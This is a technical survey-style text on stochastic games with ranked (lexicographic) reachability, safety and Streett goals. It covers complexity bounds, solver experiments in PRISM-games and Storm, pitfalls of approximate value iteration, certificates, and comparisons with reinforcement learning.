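For absorbing objectives with the reachability goals first, the algorithm for ranked goals calls a single-goal solver at most 2n times. The weights at most roughly double the number of states and have polynomially many digits. The numbers do not keep growing from goal to goal, because every round returns to the original transition probabilities. If the solver runs in polynomial or quasipolynomial time, so does the whole algorithm.

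For other rankings we can use W. Games with long-run averages reduce in polynomial time to games with a single reachability goal, so one call to the solver yields optimal strategies for both players. Fixing both strategies gives a Markov chain, from which we can compute the probability of each goal. Absorbing ranked objectives are therefore in P for any order of the goals.

With general targets, we solve the enlarged game that records the open goals. It has at most 2ⁿ times as many states as the original, so the problem is also in P if the number of goals is fixed or grows logarithmically with the number of states, since 2ⁿ is then polynomial. Each further goal at most doubles the enlarged game, which can multiply the running time by about eight if the solver takes cubic time in the number of states.

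### Many goals with general targets

A faster single-goal solver can't remove this exponential growth in general unless P equals PSPACE, which most computer scientists do not believe. The problem is PSPACE-hard even without an opponent, when Max only has to visit n target sets almost surely.

The proof translates logical formulas into games. Take the statement "for every y there is a z such that (y or z) and (not y or not z)", where y and z can be true or false. It is true, because one can always choose z to be the opposite of y. The corresponding game has two steps:

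1. A fair coin moves the token to the state *y* or the state *not y*.
2. Max moves the token to *z* or *not z*, where play ends.

Each bracket becomes a target set, so T₁ = {y, z} and T₂ = {not y, not z}. If the coin picks *y*, the token has visited T₁, and Max chooses *not z* to visit T₂. If the coin picks *not y*, the token has visited T₂, and Max chooses *z* to visit T₁. Max can visit both sets in either case, so the lex-value for Reach(T₁) and Reach(T₂) is (1, 1).

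If we change the statement to "there is a z such that for every y", it becomes false. Max now has to move before the coin. If Max chooses *z*, the play visits T₁ at once, but whether it visits T₂ depends on the coin, which gives (1, 1/2). Choosing *not z* gives (1/2, 1). The lex-value is (1, 1/2).

The same translation works for longer formulas, with a coin for each "for every", a choice by Max for each "there is", and one target set for each bracket. With k coins, each sequence of results has probability 2⁻ᵏ, so Max can visit all the targets with probability 1 only by succeeding for every sequence. This is possible exactly when the formula is true. Deciding whether such formulas are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

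Fijalkow and Horn's games without chance give the same lower bound, with Min in place of the coins. So either an opponent or chance alone is enough for the hardness.

#### The problem of long numbers

We could try to solve every ranked game with polynomial memory by going through the stages recursively and keeping only the current chain in memory. At most n stages are open at once, since each new stage settles at least one goal. This works well for deciding whether all goals can be met almost surely, because each later stage only has to return "yes" or "no".

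A stage generally returns probabilities, which can take many digits to write. Suppose a stage ends in one of three states, each with probability 1/3, and the later stages give these states the values 1/3, 1/5 and 1/7. The stage's value is their average, 71/315. The denominators multiply, so if a stage can end in k different states, its value may need about k times as many digits as the values of the stages after it. Over n stages, the bound on the number of digits grows like kⁿ. A number that long does not fit in polynomial memory. Rounding does not solve the problem, because the less important goals count only when two actions tie exactly on the more important ones.

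The computer can avoid storing these numbers in full by calculating each digit when it is needed and then discarding it. School methods for addition and multiplication produce the result digit by digit from the digits of the inputs, and they require storing only some positions and a carry. These positions are short, since a position among kⁿ digits can be written with about n·log k digits.

The value of a stage can then be found as follows:

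1. Go through all memoryless deterministic strategies of Max for this stage and, for each one, through all those of Min. There are exponentially many, but each is short enough to write down.
2. For each pair, compute the probabilities of ending the stage in its various exit states. These depend only on the original game, so they are fractions of polynomial length.
3. Average the later lex-values with these probabilities. Represent every value by a numerator and a denominator, so that comparing two values takes only additions and multiplications.
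4. Remember the best reply of Min found so far and the best strategy of Max found so far, but not their values. Compare new candidates with them digit by digit.
5. Whenever this requires a digit of a later lex-value, run the same procedure for the later stage.

At most n copies of the procedure are active at once, and each needs polynomial memory. The procedure recomputes the same digits so many times that it is impractical, but it shows that the decision problem is in PSPACE for every ranking of reachability and safety goals. This closes the gap between the upper and lower bounds of Chatterjee and colleagues. The general problem is therefore PSPACE-complete when the goals are ranked, whereas it is not known to be decidable when the goals have required minimum probabilities instead.

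## Software, running times and checking the answer

Chatterjee and colleagues built a prototype of their two algorithms, one for absorbing objectives and one for general objectives, in PRISM-games, a widely used program for analysing stochastic games. The prototype solves each single-goal game with PRISM-games' existing value iteration. They ran it on a 2.4 GHz quad-core processor with 4 GB of memory and timed only the solving, not the construction of the game.

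### Four case studies

The test games come from earlier literature:

- **Dice.** Two players throw dice a fixed number of times. Max wants above all to win, and otherwise to draw.
- **Car.** An autonomous car drives through a road network. It should avoid an accident and then reach its destination.
- **Rescue.** A robot searches a grid for a panicking person, who moves partly at random and partly as Min decides. The robot's own moves sometimes go astray, and some of them damage it with probability 0.01, which makes later moves less reliable. The first goal is to save the person, the second to avoid damage.
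- **Pursuit.** An intruder on a grid should avoid an observer, then leave the grid, then find a treasure. The observer notices the intruder only at close range and otherwise wanders at random. The intruder can stop anywhere to search, and each search succeeds with probability 0.1.

In the table, "separately" is the total time for solving each goal alone in the full game. This gives the best probability for each goal, but not a single strategy for all of them. The last two columns show the average number of actions per state before and after pruning, and how many of the possible stages the program had to solve.

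| Game | States | Ranked | Separately | Actions per state | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice, 50 throws | 96,295 | 3 s | 2 s | 1.48, then 1.48 | 1 of 3 |
| Car | 502 | under 1 s | under 1 s | 1.56, then 1.07 | 3 of 3 |
| Rescue, 5×5 | 25,000 | 10 s | 7 s | 2.44, then 1.02 | 3 of 3 |
| Rescue, 8×8 | 163,840 | 152 s | 117 s | 2.50, then 1.01 | 3 of 3 |
| Rescue, 10×10 | 400,000 | 548 s | 435 s | 2.52, then 1.01 | 3 of 3 |
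| Pursuit, 10×10 | 106,524 | 15 s | 10 s | 2.17, then 1.55 and 1.36 | 4 of 7 |
| Pursuit, 15×15 | 480,464 | 85 s | 50 s | 2.14, then 1.52 and 1.36 | 4 of 7 |
| Pursuit, 20×20 | 1,436,404 | 281 s | 172 s | 2.13, then 1.51 and 1.37 | 4 of 7 |

Ranking the goals adds little running time here. Solving the largest rescue game with ranked goals took 1.26 times as long as solving its goals separately, and the largest pursuit game took 1.63 times as long. The general bound from the earlier sections allows a larger increase in solver calls, from 2 to as many as 6 for the rescue game and from 3 to as many as 16 for the pursuit game.

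Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that pruning explains the difference between the two. In the rescue game, pruning for the first goal leaves 1.01 actions per state, so there is almost nothing left to decide for the second. Solving the first goal alone takes 435 seconds, nearly all of the time needed to solve the goals separately. In the pursuit game, the first goal takes 3 seconds but leaves 1.51 actions per state, so the program still has choices to make for the exit and the treasure. The dice game, where pruning removes almost nothing, would be a good test of this explanation, but its times are too short to be informative after rounding to whole seconds.

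None of the games has more than three goals, so the exponential growth in the number of stages hardly shows. Chatterjee and colleagues knew of no natural example with many more goals. In the car and pursuit games, a safety goal ranks above a reachability goal, which is the case where the algorithm can return entries that are too low. The published results give times but no lex-values, so one can't tell from them whether that happened.

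### When approximate numbers break a tie

The pruning step has to recognize exact ties, but value iteration produces approximations. Chatterjee and colleagues say that their prototype therefore cannot compute exact lex-values, and that they aimed to measure the overhead. The prototype stops when no value grows by more than 10⁻⁸ in one round.

A small game with two reachability goals shows what can go wrong. Its four sinks are named after the goals they meet: *both*, *first only*, *second only* and *neither*.

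| State | Who chooses | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | Max | direct | *first only* with probability 1/3, *neither* 2/3 |
| start | Max | detour | loop |
| loop | nobody (one action) | | leaves with probability 10⁻⁸, otherwise loop again |

A token that leaves the loop moves to *both* with probability 1/3 and to *second only* with probability 2/3. It leaves almost surely, so the detour is worth (1/3, 1). The direct route is worth (1/3, 0), so Max should take the detour.

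Value iteration for the first goal starts with 0 at the loop. The first round raises this to about 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ and gives the start a value of 1/3 through the direct route. The second round raises the loop's value to about 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ and changes nothing else. No value grew by more than 10⁻⁸ in this round, so the program stops. Because the detour's computed value is almost 0, the program deletes it and solves the second goal with only the direct route left. The result is (1/3, 0) instead of (1/3, 1).

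A stricter test does not help much. With a threshold of 10⁻¹², the program would run for about 800 million rounds and stop 0.0001 short of 1/3. If it instead stopped when the relative change fell below 10⁻⁸, it would stop at about 1/6. The numbers for the loop stay below 1/3 after any finite number of rounds, so a program that compares them literally will always delete the detour.

Keeping every action within some tolerance of the best, the obvious remedy, can do even more damage. Suppose a robot should first avoid crashing and then find a treasure. It can leave, which is safe, or search. Each search crashes it with probability 0.0009, finds the treasure with probability 0.0001, and otherwise changes nothing. Searching once and then leaving is safe with probability 0.9991, so a tolerance of 0.001 keeps the search action. But to achieve the second goal, the robot then searches until it either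 crashes or finds the treasure. It crashes with probability 0.9 and finds the treasure with probability 0.1, although it could have left safely. The earlier bound on the total loss does not apply, because it requires a fixed number of steps.

#### Estimated probabilities

Exact arithmetic would solve the loop game correctly, but only if the probabilities in the model are right. Suppose the direct route meets the first goal with probability 1/3 + 10⁻⁹. As in the earlier crash example, this breaks the tie, and the lex-value changes from (1/3, 1) to (1/3 + 10⁻⁹, 0). A designer would need about 2 × 10¹⁷ trials to detect the difference in probability.

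The detour still yields (1/3, 1), so a designer who ignores the difference gives up one billionth of the first goal and keeps all of the second. The lex-value and the choice of strategy change abruptly, but the performance of a given strategy does not.

Some ties survive errors in the estimates. In a finite game, whether a goal has value 0 or value 1 depends only on which moves are possible, not on how likely they are. Two actions that both avoid a crash with certainty therefore stay tied as long as the designer has not overlooked a possible move. An action that only postpones a decision, such as returning to q in the eight-state game, also ties because of the game's structure rather than the estimated probabilities. But a tie between two separately measured risks is a coincidence, so a lower-ranked goal that depends on it cannot reliably influence what Max does.

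### Solvers that know their error

Kelmendi and colleagues published the first version of value iteration with an error bound for stochastic games with a reachability goal. It computes a rising sequence of lower bounds and a falling sequence of upper bounds, and stops when the two are close enough.

The upper bounds cause the difficulty. In the game with the states home and away, they get stuck at 3/4 although the value is 2/3. One remedy, called *deflating*, is to find regions where Max could circle forever and work out the most Max could get by leaving. Here the best way to leave is by trying at home, which is worth at most 2/5 + (2/5)·(3/4) = 0.7. Circling forever is worth 0, so both upper bounds can drop to 0.7. Repeating the step gives 0.68, then 0.672, and the bounds approach 2/3.

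In a Markov decision process, it is simpler to merge each such region into a single state. Kelmendi and colleagues show why this fails with two players. Suppose Min chooses between two states of Max, whose exits are worth α and β. If α is smaller, Min's state should be merged with the first, and if β is smaller, with the second. If they are equal, either merger is correct, but bounds that converge only in the limit may never reveal the equality.

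With ranked goals, a program must determine whether two actions tie exactly, whereas with a single goal an answer within a small error is good enough. If one action's upper bound lies below another's lower bound, the first action is worse and the program can safely delete it. In the loop game, however, the bounds for the two routes overlap forever, so the program can never tell from them whether the routes tie or differ by a billionth. Rounding to the only possible fraction would resolve this, but *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger, 2023) reports that value iteration may need exponentially many rounds for an exact result, even in games with one player.

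Several newer methods narrow the bounds faster or apply to more kinds of goals:

- Azeem, Evangelidis and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic and Topological Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games*, guess an upper bound from the lower one and then check the guess. They also give an efficient method for precise solutions, which is what pruning needs.
- Křetínský and colleagues extend guaranteed bounds to total rewards and long-run averages. Their method also provides bounds for strategy iteration while it is still running, so a user can stop it early.
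- *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* also keeps track of the probability that play is still undecided. At the loop above, one round meets the first goal with probability (1/3)·10⁻⁸ and leaves play undecided with probability 1 − 10⁻⁸. If every round does the same, the total is (1/3)·10⁻⁸ / 10⁻⁸ = 1/3. For this state, a single round gives what ordinary value iteration misses after hundreds of millions.

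#### What the available tools can do

*Playing Games with your PET* (Meggendorfer and Weininger, 2024) presents PET2, the first tool to solve stochastic games both efficiently and with guaranteed error bounds. It handles reachability, safety and long-run averages. It can simulate plays to find the states that matter for the answer and leave much of the rest unexplored. In the paper's tests, PET2 was faster than PRISM-games and TEMPEST, which do not guarantee their results and both returned some wrong answers.

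Tool support was still limited in September 2026. According to *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026), PRISM-games verifies reachability and safety in stochastic games, while Storm, another leading tool, can read such games but not solve them.

The prototype in PRISM-games appears to be the only published solver for games with ranked goals. PET2 takes one goal at a time, but it handles long-run averages, so one could give it the weighted payoff W from the previous section. However, PET2 outputs a value and not a strategy, and in games that need a tiny e, the error allowed in that value must be tiny too.

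### Checking a given strategy

It is often easier to check a strategy than to find one. Suppose a program returns a memoryless deterministic strategy for Max together with a list of lex-values, and the objective is absorbing. A designer can run three checks:

1. **Are the actions lex-optimal?** In each state of Max, average the claimed lex-values over the next states for every action, and see whether the chosen action has the largest average.
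2. **Does play reach the final set almost surely?** This depends only on which moves are possible. Fix Max's strategy and look for a set of states outside the final set in which Min can keep the token forever. If no such set exists, the strategy passes.
3. **What does the strategy really guarantee?** Solve the Markov decision process that Max's strategy leaves to Min, and compare the result with the claimed values.

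In the eight-state game, "always hedge" passes all three checks, while "always return" fails the second.

The first two checks amount to the final-set theorem, and they prove optimality only if the claimed values are correct. The third does not require the values to be correct, but it proves less. For example, if a program wrongly deletes the detour in the loop game, it returns the direct route with the value (1/3, 0). The third check confirms that the direct route guarantees exactly this value, but it cannot show that Max could do better.

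To rule that out, we also need a strategy for Min. Fixing Min's strategy leaves a Markov decision process for Max, and solving it gives the most Max can achieve against that strategy. If this equals what Max's strategy guarantees, then by determinacy both strategies are lex-optimal and the common value is the lex-value. In the loop game Min has no choices, so this process is the whole game. Solving it exactly gives (1/3, 1), and the mismatch reveals the error. This two-sided test works for every ranking, whereas the second check can reject a good strategy if a safety goal ranks above a reachability goal. For general targets, we run the same test on the enlarged game that records the open goals.

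With several goals, solving the one-player problem that remains still involves ties, so it requires exact arithmetic. Computing the floor for each goal separately involves no ties, and nearly all major model checkers can do it with guaranteed error bounds.

### Certificates for a small, trusted checker

These checks still rely on software, which can fail because of programming bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding, or faults in other programs that it calls. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) propose that the solver output a *certificate*, a short proof of its answer that a much simpler program can check. The certificates apply to Markov decision processes, which is enough here because fixing one player's strategy turns the game into one.

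In the home and away example, Max always tries. To prove that this strategy reaches the goal with probability at least 2/3 whatever Min does, we use a certificate that gives each state a probability x and a rank r.

| State | x | r |
|---|---|---|
| goal | 1 | 0 |
| home | 2/3 | 1 |
| away | 2/3 | 2 |
| trap | 0 | ∞ |

The checker tests three conditions.

- **No state claims too much.** Outside the target, x is at most the average of x over the next states, for every available action. At away, returning gives 2/3 and pushing gives 3/4, and neither is below 2/3.
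- **The ranks are honest.** Outside the target, each action must have a possible next state whose rank is lower by at least 1, unless the state's own rank is infinite. From home, trying can lead to the goal. From away, returning leads to home and pushing can lead to the goal.
- **Positive claims have finite ranks.** Wherever x is positive, r is finite.

The ranks rule out the circular reasoning that makes reachability values hard to prove. If Max always passes, then x = 0.7 at both home and away meets the first condition. But home would need a higher rank than away, because passing leads from home to away, and away would need a higher rank than home, because Min can return. Only infinite ranks meet both requirements, and the third condition then rules out a positive x.

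An upper bound needs only the numbers x, not the ranks. We fix Min's strategy "always return" and show that Max then reaches the goal from home or away with probability at most 2/3. Passing and returning lead to states with x = 2/3, and trying gives an average of 2/5 + (2/5)·(2/3) = 2/3. No action raises x on average, so the bound holds. The two certificates together prove that the value of the game is exactly 2/3. For safety goals this is reversed, and the lower bound on what Max guarantees needs no ranks.

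The team added certificates to Storm and proved the method sound in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a computer checks every step. They used this proof to generate a checker that works with exact fractions. Their two best methods together solved and certified 396 of 447 test problems, with a limit of 15 minutes per attempt. Producing a certificate usually at most doubled the running time of the exact method and multiplied that of the approximate method by 1.5 to 4. The checker finished within a few seconds for about 100,000 states and usually within 30 seconds for about a million. The rescue game has 400,000 states, which is within this range.

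The checker rejected many certificates produced by value iteration in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, because a tiny rounding error can violate an inequality. The team reduced the failures by always rounding in the safe direction and by mixing each new value with the old one. Checking certificates also helped them find bugs in their implementation. Nobody has yet verified the step that builds the decision process from the designer's description. A certificate with a margin of error also cannot confirm a tie, though one from an exact solver can.

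Stochastic games themselves were left for future work, and Baier and colleagues have since taken a step towards them for safety goals. Their certificate gives each state a risk x between 0 and 1, with x = 1 on the states to avoid. In Min's states, no action may raise x on average. In Max's states, the strategy's choice may not raise x on average. The strategy then violates the safety goal with probability at most the starting state's x, even if it uses memory or randomness. In one of their examples, a robot must keep its probability of getting stuck to at most 1/4. A risky road strands it half the time, so it may take that road with probability up to 1/2.

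Such a certificate limits the total risk, which the tolerance in the treasure example failed to do. Suppose the robot there may crash with probability at most 0.01. If it searches with probability p at each visit and leaves otherwise, the certificate requires

p·(0.0009 + 0.999·0.01) ≤ 0.01,

where 0.999 is the probability that a search changes nothing. Hence p can be at most about 0.918. The robot may search again and again, but it must leave often enough that the risk never adds up to more than one percent.

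## Ranked goals about behaviour that never ends

A single visit to the target set settles each of the goals so far. But if the goal is for a robot to return to its charger infinitely often, no finite stretch of play settles it, because the robot may still return infinitely often or never again. We therefore cannot divide the game into stages.

In the second half of their journal paper, Chatterjee and colleagues solve ranked goals of this kind for Markov decision processes, in which Max faces only chance.

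### Streett conditions

A *Streett condition* is a list of pairs of state sets, (A₁, B₁), …, (Aₘ, Bₘ). A play meets it if, for every pair, the token visits Aⱼ only finitely often or visits Bⱼ infinitely often. Three examples with one pair each are:

- **Return to the charger again and again.** A contains all states, and B contains the charger.
- **Eventually stay out of the puddle.** A contains the puddle, and B is empty.
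- **Never stop answering requests.** A contains the states where a request arrives, and B those where the robot answers one.

A *parity condition* is another common format. It gives each state a number, and the largest number among the states that the token visits infinitely often must be even. We can rewrite it as a Streett condition with one pair for each odd number k, where A contains the states numbered k and B contains the states with a larger even number.

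Some goals depend on more than the current state. To express Safe(T), for example, we add a bit to each state that records whether the token has visited T. More generally, we can run a finite automaton alongside the play and add its memory to the states. Goals that an automaton can track this way are called *ω-regular*. They include every goal that can be written in linear temporal logic, a standard language for such requirements. Translating a formula may produce an automaton whose size is doubly exponential in the formula's length, and each further automaton multiplies the number of states again.

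Ranking Streett conditions is easy because a play meets two of them exactly when it meets the single Streett condition that combines their pairs.

### End components

A set E of states is an *end component* if some set of actions keeps the token in E and connects every state of E to every other. In a Markov decision process, Max can keep the token in E and almost surely visit all its states infinitely often, for instance by choosing among these actions at random. Conversely, whatever Max does, the states that the token visits infinitely often almost surely form an end component.

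If Max stays in E, the best probability of meeting a Streett condition is either 0 or 1. If some strategy meets the condition with positive probability, then E contains an end component D, possibly smaller than E, such that the condition holds whenever the states visited infinitely often are exactly those of D. Max can almost surely reach D from anywhere in E, then stay there and visit all its states infinitely often.

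The following test decides whether such a D exists:

1. Look for bad states. A state is bad if it belongs to some Aⱼ but the component contains no state of Bⱼ.
2. If there are none, touring the whole component meets the condition, and the test succeeds.
3. Otherwise, remove the bad states and every action that might lead to them. Split what remains into its largest end components and test each of these in the same way. If nothing remains, the test fails.

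The test takes polynomial time, because every repetition removes at least one state.

### Adding the goals one at a time

For ranked goals, the algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues begins with the largest end components of the whole process, which never overlap. In each component, it starts with an empty list of pairs and goes through the goals in order of importance. For each goal, it adds the goal's pairs to the list and runs the test. If the test succeeds, the algorithm keeps those pairs and gives the goal the entry 1; otherwise, it removes them and gives the goal the entry 0.

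The algorithm must then decide which component Max should aim for. It adds a sink for each component, which represents staying in that component forever, and gives every state of the component an action that leads to this sink. The target set Tᵢ consists of the sinks whose component has a 1 for goal i. The result is a ranked reachability problem with sinks, which the earlier algorithm solves in polynomial time when there is only one player.

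#### An example with three goals

A robot starts at a gate and chooses how to enter a building.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| gate | lift | hall with probability 9/10, cellar 1/10 |
| gate | ramp | hall with probability 9/10, annex 1/10 |
| gate | stairs | annex |
| hall | work | site with probability 1/2, puddle 1/2 |
| hall | charge | charger |
| site, puddle, charger | (one action) | hall |

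The annex, which has a charger of its own, and the cellar are sinks. The goals, in order of importance, are:

1. visit the site again and again;
2. enter the puddle only finitely often;
3. visit a charger again and again.

The largest end components are {hall, site, puddle, charger}, {annex} and {cellar}. In the first of them, the algorithm proceeds as follows.

- **Goal 1.** The component contains the site, so no state is bad and the goal stays.
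- **Goals 1 and 2.** The puddle is bad. Removing it also removes the action *work*, which might lead there, so the robot can no longer get from the hall to the site. Only {hall, charger} remains as an end component. It doesn't contain the site, so both its states are bad for goal 1. Nothing remains, and the algorithm drops goal 2.
- **Goals 1 and 3.** The component contains both the site and the charger, so goal 3 stays.

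The result is (1, 0, 1). The annex gets (0, 1, 1) and the cellar (0, 1, 0). At the gate, Max compares

- lift: 0.9·(1, 0, 1) + 0.1·(0, 1, 0) = (0.9, 0.1, 0.9);
- ramp: 0.9·(1, 0, 1) + 0.1·(0, 1, 1) = (0.9, 0.1, 1);
- stairs: (0, 1, 1).

The ramp is lexicographically best. If goal 2 ranked above goal 1, the robot would never work in the hall, and the algorithm would drop goal 1 there instead.

A dropped goal has no further influence inside the component. If a second route to work led through the puddle only once in a thousand trips, the robot would still enter the puddle infinitely often. Goal 2 would score 0 on either route, so the algorithm would not favour the drier one. A designer who cares how often the robot gets wet needs a goal that measures the frequency of visits, such as a long-run average.

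#### Randomization or memory

In the hall, the robot must work infinitely often and charge infinitely often, so a memoryless deterministic strategy misses one of the two goals. Alternating between the actions meets both, and so does flipping a coin on every visit.

Chatterjee and colleagues show that this holds in general. Inside end components, Max needs either randomization or memory, and a deterministic strategy needs at most as many memory states as the process has states. Elsewhere, memoryless deterministic strategies are enough.

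Once the states include the automata's memory, neither the memory nor the running time grows exponentially with the number of goals. But writing n Reach goals with general targets as Streett conditions can still require 2ⁿ copies of each state, as in the earlier enlarged game.

### Comparison with reinforcement learning

The algorithm needs all the transition probabilities as input. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) had already presented a method that works without them. The method learns a strategy by trial and error, using rewards that encode the ranking.

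The program keeps one bit for each goal and sets it when the play makes progress on that goal, for example by visiting the charger. The learner can then try to collect a reward. With a small probability 1 − ζ, the run ends and the learner receives the weight of every goal whose bit is set. Otherwise the bits return to 0 and the run continues. A strategy that keeps making progress on a goal will almost surely receive that goal's weight in the end.

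Each goal's weight is f times that of the next goal. Hahn and colleagues prove that this respects the ranking if f is at least 1 + 1/d, where d is again the smallest nonzero difference in any one entry. This is the earlier condition e/(1 − e) ≤ d for the weighted payoff W, with f = 1/e. They also need ζ close enough to 1, because a run may otherwise end with a payout for progress the robot made before settling into its final routine. This error is at most 1 − ζ times the expected number of payout chances before that point. Because even a tiny error can break a tie, the method uses weights instead of comparing the probabilities lexicographically.

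With suitable f and ζ, a strategy that is optimal for the rewards is also lex-optimal. But the right values depend on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know. Hahn and colleagues set f to 10 or 20 in their ranked experiments. For f = 10, their proof covers only differences of at least 1/9, and the learner would wrongly turn down the earlier bet on ten heads in a row.

#### Models and times

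Chatterjee and colleagues implemented their algorithm in Storm and ran both methods on these models:

- **Cleaning.** A robot cleans the upper floor of a house. If it tries to clean the stairs, it falls down half the time and can then clean only the ground floor.
- **Grid.** A robot visits outposts, avoids dangerous fields and recharges. Each move takes it one or two fields, with equal probability if there is room.
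- **Virus.** An attacker tries to infect particular computers in a 3×3 network in a prescribed way.
- **Drone.** An unmanned aircraft must avoid restricted zones and then visit three waypoints.

The "order" column shows how the goals were ranked, and the probabilities are listed in that order. Component counts can exceed state counts because components are counted in the process with the automata added.

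| Model | States | Components | Order | Probabilities | Exact algorithm | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 5 | 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0, 0 | under 1 s | 2 s |
| Cleaning | 5 | 4 | 2, 1, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | under 1 s | 3 s |
| Grid 4×4 | 16 | 14 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0, 1 | under 1 s | 13 s |
| Grid 4×7 | 28 | 46 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0.75, 0.25 | under 1 s | 44 s |
| Grid 30×30 | 900 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | under 1 s | 9 s |
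| Virus | 809 | 1,042 | 1, 2 | 1, 0 | 28 s | 87 s |
| Virus | 809 | 1,042 | 2, 1 | 1, 0.25 | 28 s | 405 s |
| Drone | 11,448 | 6,578 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 1,367 s | 213 s |

In the 4×4 grid, the algorithm drops the second goal, as in our example. The robot can keep returning to all four outposts forever, but its uncertain steps will sometimes take it into danger.

The exact algorithm is faster than learning on every model except the drone model. Chatterjee and colleagues attribute its slower time there to the larger state space and especially to the number of end components. The grid results are consistent with the role of end components, since the algorithm solves a grid with 900 states and two end components in less than a second. However, one drone model is weak evidence of how the two methods scale. The learning times also exclude the time Hahn and colleagues spent tuning the parameters by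 hand for each model to keep training short.

When the exact algorithm finishes, it returns the lex-value and an optimal strategy for the given model. The learner works without a model, but if its parameters are unsuitable or training stops too early, its strategy can be arbitrarily far from optimal. In their experiments, Hahn and colleagues computed afterwards what the learned strategies achieve, which requires the model.

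*Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) extends the learning method to also allow goals of equal rank. In the 4×7 grid, the second goal is to avoid danger and the third is to reach a charger. Under the strict ranking, the robot avoids danger with probability 0.75 and reaches a charger with probability 0.25. If these two goals have equal weight below the first, the robot takes another route and the probabilities become 0.5 and 1. The first goal has probability 1 in both cases, so the strict ranking lowers the probability of reaching a charger by 0.75 to raise the probability of avoiding danger by 0.25.

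### Why an opponent makes this harder

With two players, the states of an end component need not have the same value. Suppose Max owns state x, Min owns state y, and each player can either stay or move to the other state. The players could circle between x and y forever, so {x, y} is an end component. Max wants to visit x infinitely often. State x has value 1 because Max can stay there, while y has value 0 because Min can stay there, so we cannot replace the component by a single sink.

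Chatterjee and colleagues expect that a finer division of end components would solve this problem, but they point out a second one. It arises even if only one player has choices inside each component, so that its states do share a value. In Min's components, Min wants to violate as many goals as possible, in order of importance. To violate one Streett condition, Min needs any one pair for which the token visits Aⱼ infinitely often and Bⱼ only finitely often, which is an "or" over the pairs. To violate several goals at once, Min needs such a pair for every goal, which is an "and" of these "or" conditions. Joining the lists no longer expresses this. For three goals with four pairs each, Min has 4³ = 64 combinations of pairs to choose from.

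The weighted payoff W still combines the goals into one number, but that number now depends on which states the token visits infinitely often. Our earlier proof compared finitely many memoryless strategies, but here the players may have to remember, for example, the order in which the token last visited the states. With ten states there are more than 3.6 million such orders. Even if the rest of the proof carries over, it does not yield a practical algorithm.

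### Goals that must hold on every play

A designer may want the first goal to hold *surely*, that is, on every possible play, including those with probability 0. For a safety goal, this is the same as requiring probability 1, because any possible violation happens after finitely many moves and so has positive probability. To avoid T surely and reach a target almost surely, Max can delete every action that might make a visit to T unavoidable and then play a memoryless strategy for the target, which is enough even against Min.

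The difference matters for recurring goals. Suppose a radio sends messages one after another. Each attempt to send a message succeeds with probability 1/2, and Max can skip a message at any time. Max must surely get through infinitely many messages, by sending or skipping each one. Max should also almost surely skip only finitely many.

If Max never skips, the second goal holds, but on one possible play every attempt fails and the radio never finishes with a message. To meet the first goal surely, Max must therefore eventually give up on any message that keeps failing. A finite-memory strategy that does this has a fixed limit N on the number of attempts per message, because a longer run of failures would repeat a memory state and could continue forever. Each message is then skipped with probability at least 2⁻ᴺ, so Max almost surely skips infinitely many and the second goal has probability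 0. With infinite memory, Max can allow k attempts for message k. The expected number of skipped messages is then 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so Max almost surely skips only finitely many and the second goal has probability 1.

*Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* (Chatterjee and Piterman, 2019) studies such pairs of parity goals for controllers with finite memory. Deciding whether Max can meet one goal surely and the other almost surely is in NP ∩ coNP when Max is the only player, and coNP-complete when Max has an opponent.

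#### A sure goal above ranked prizes

In *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives*, Berthon, Katoen and Winkler (2024) combine one sure parity goal with several ranked reachability goals whose targets are sinks, in a setting with no opponent. They show that a lex-optimal strategy may not exist, and illustrate this with a game show in which a contestant can win a bike, a surfboard or both. The contestant first picks one of two pairs of dice and then rolls either die of that pair.

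| Pair | Red die | Green die |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | roll again 1/2, both 1/6, bike 1/3 | board 1 |
| 2 | roll again 1/2, both 1/6, board 1/3 | both 1/3, bike 1/3, board 1/3 |

The sure goal is that the game ends. If the contestant ranks the bike first, the best plan is to roll the red die of pair 1 up to N times and then switch to the green die. This wins the bike with probability 1 − 2⁻ᴺ. A larger N is always better, but the contestant may not roll forever, so no strategy is optimal. The lexicographic supremum is (1, 0), although the values of these strategies approach (1, 1/3).

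If the board ranks first, an optimal strategy exists. The contestant rolls the green die of pair 1 at once and gets (1, 0), the board for certain and no chance of the bike. Rolling the red die of pair 2 up to ten times, and then its green die, would give about (0.9997, 0.334). Under this ranking, the contestant gives up a one-third chance of the bike to raise the probability of getting the board by 0.0003.

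Berthon and colleagues decide whether an optimal strategy exists by solving polynomially many parity games, which puts the problem in NP ∩ coNP. Parity games reduce to stochastic games, so the 2026 polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic games puts the problem in P. When an optimal strategy exists, it needs only polynomial memory.

#### A sure goal against an opponent

Yamauchi and Tei (2026), in *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints*, add an opponent. Max must meet one goal surely and wants the highest guaranteed probability for a second, using a deterministic controller with finite memory. The paper, from November 2026, separates three questions and settles their complexity for Streett conditions:

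- Deciding whether Max can guarantee a given probability is coNP-complete.
- Deciding whether any finite controller attains the best probability is complete for Pᴺᴾ, the problems solvable in polynomial time with a subroutine for NP.
- Computing the best probability exactly is complete for FPᴺᴾ, the corresponding class for problems whose answer is a number or text.

The value alone does not answer the second question, as one of their examples shows. Max can keep trying to reach a goal but must eventually stop in every possible play. After each attempt, Min either lets the token through or tosses a coin. If Min always tosses, N attempts succeed with probability 1 − 2⁻ᴺ, so the value is 1 but no controller attains it. If Min always lets the token through, the value is also 1, and Max attains it with a single attempt.

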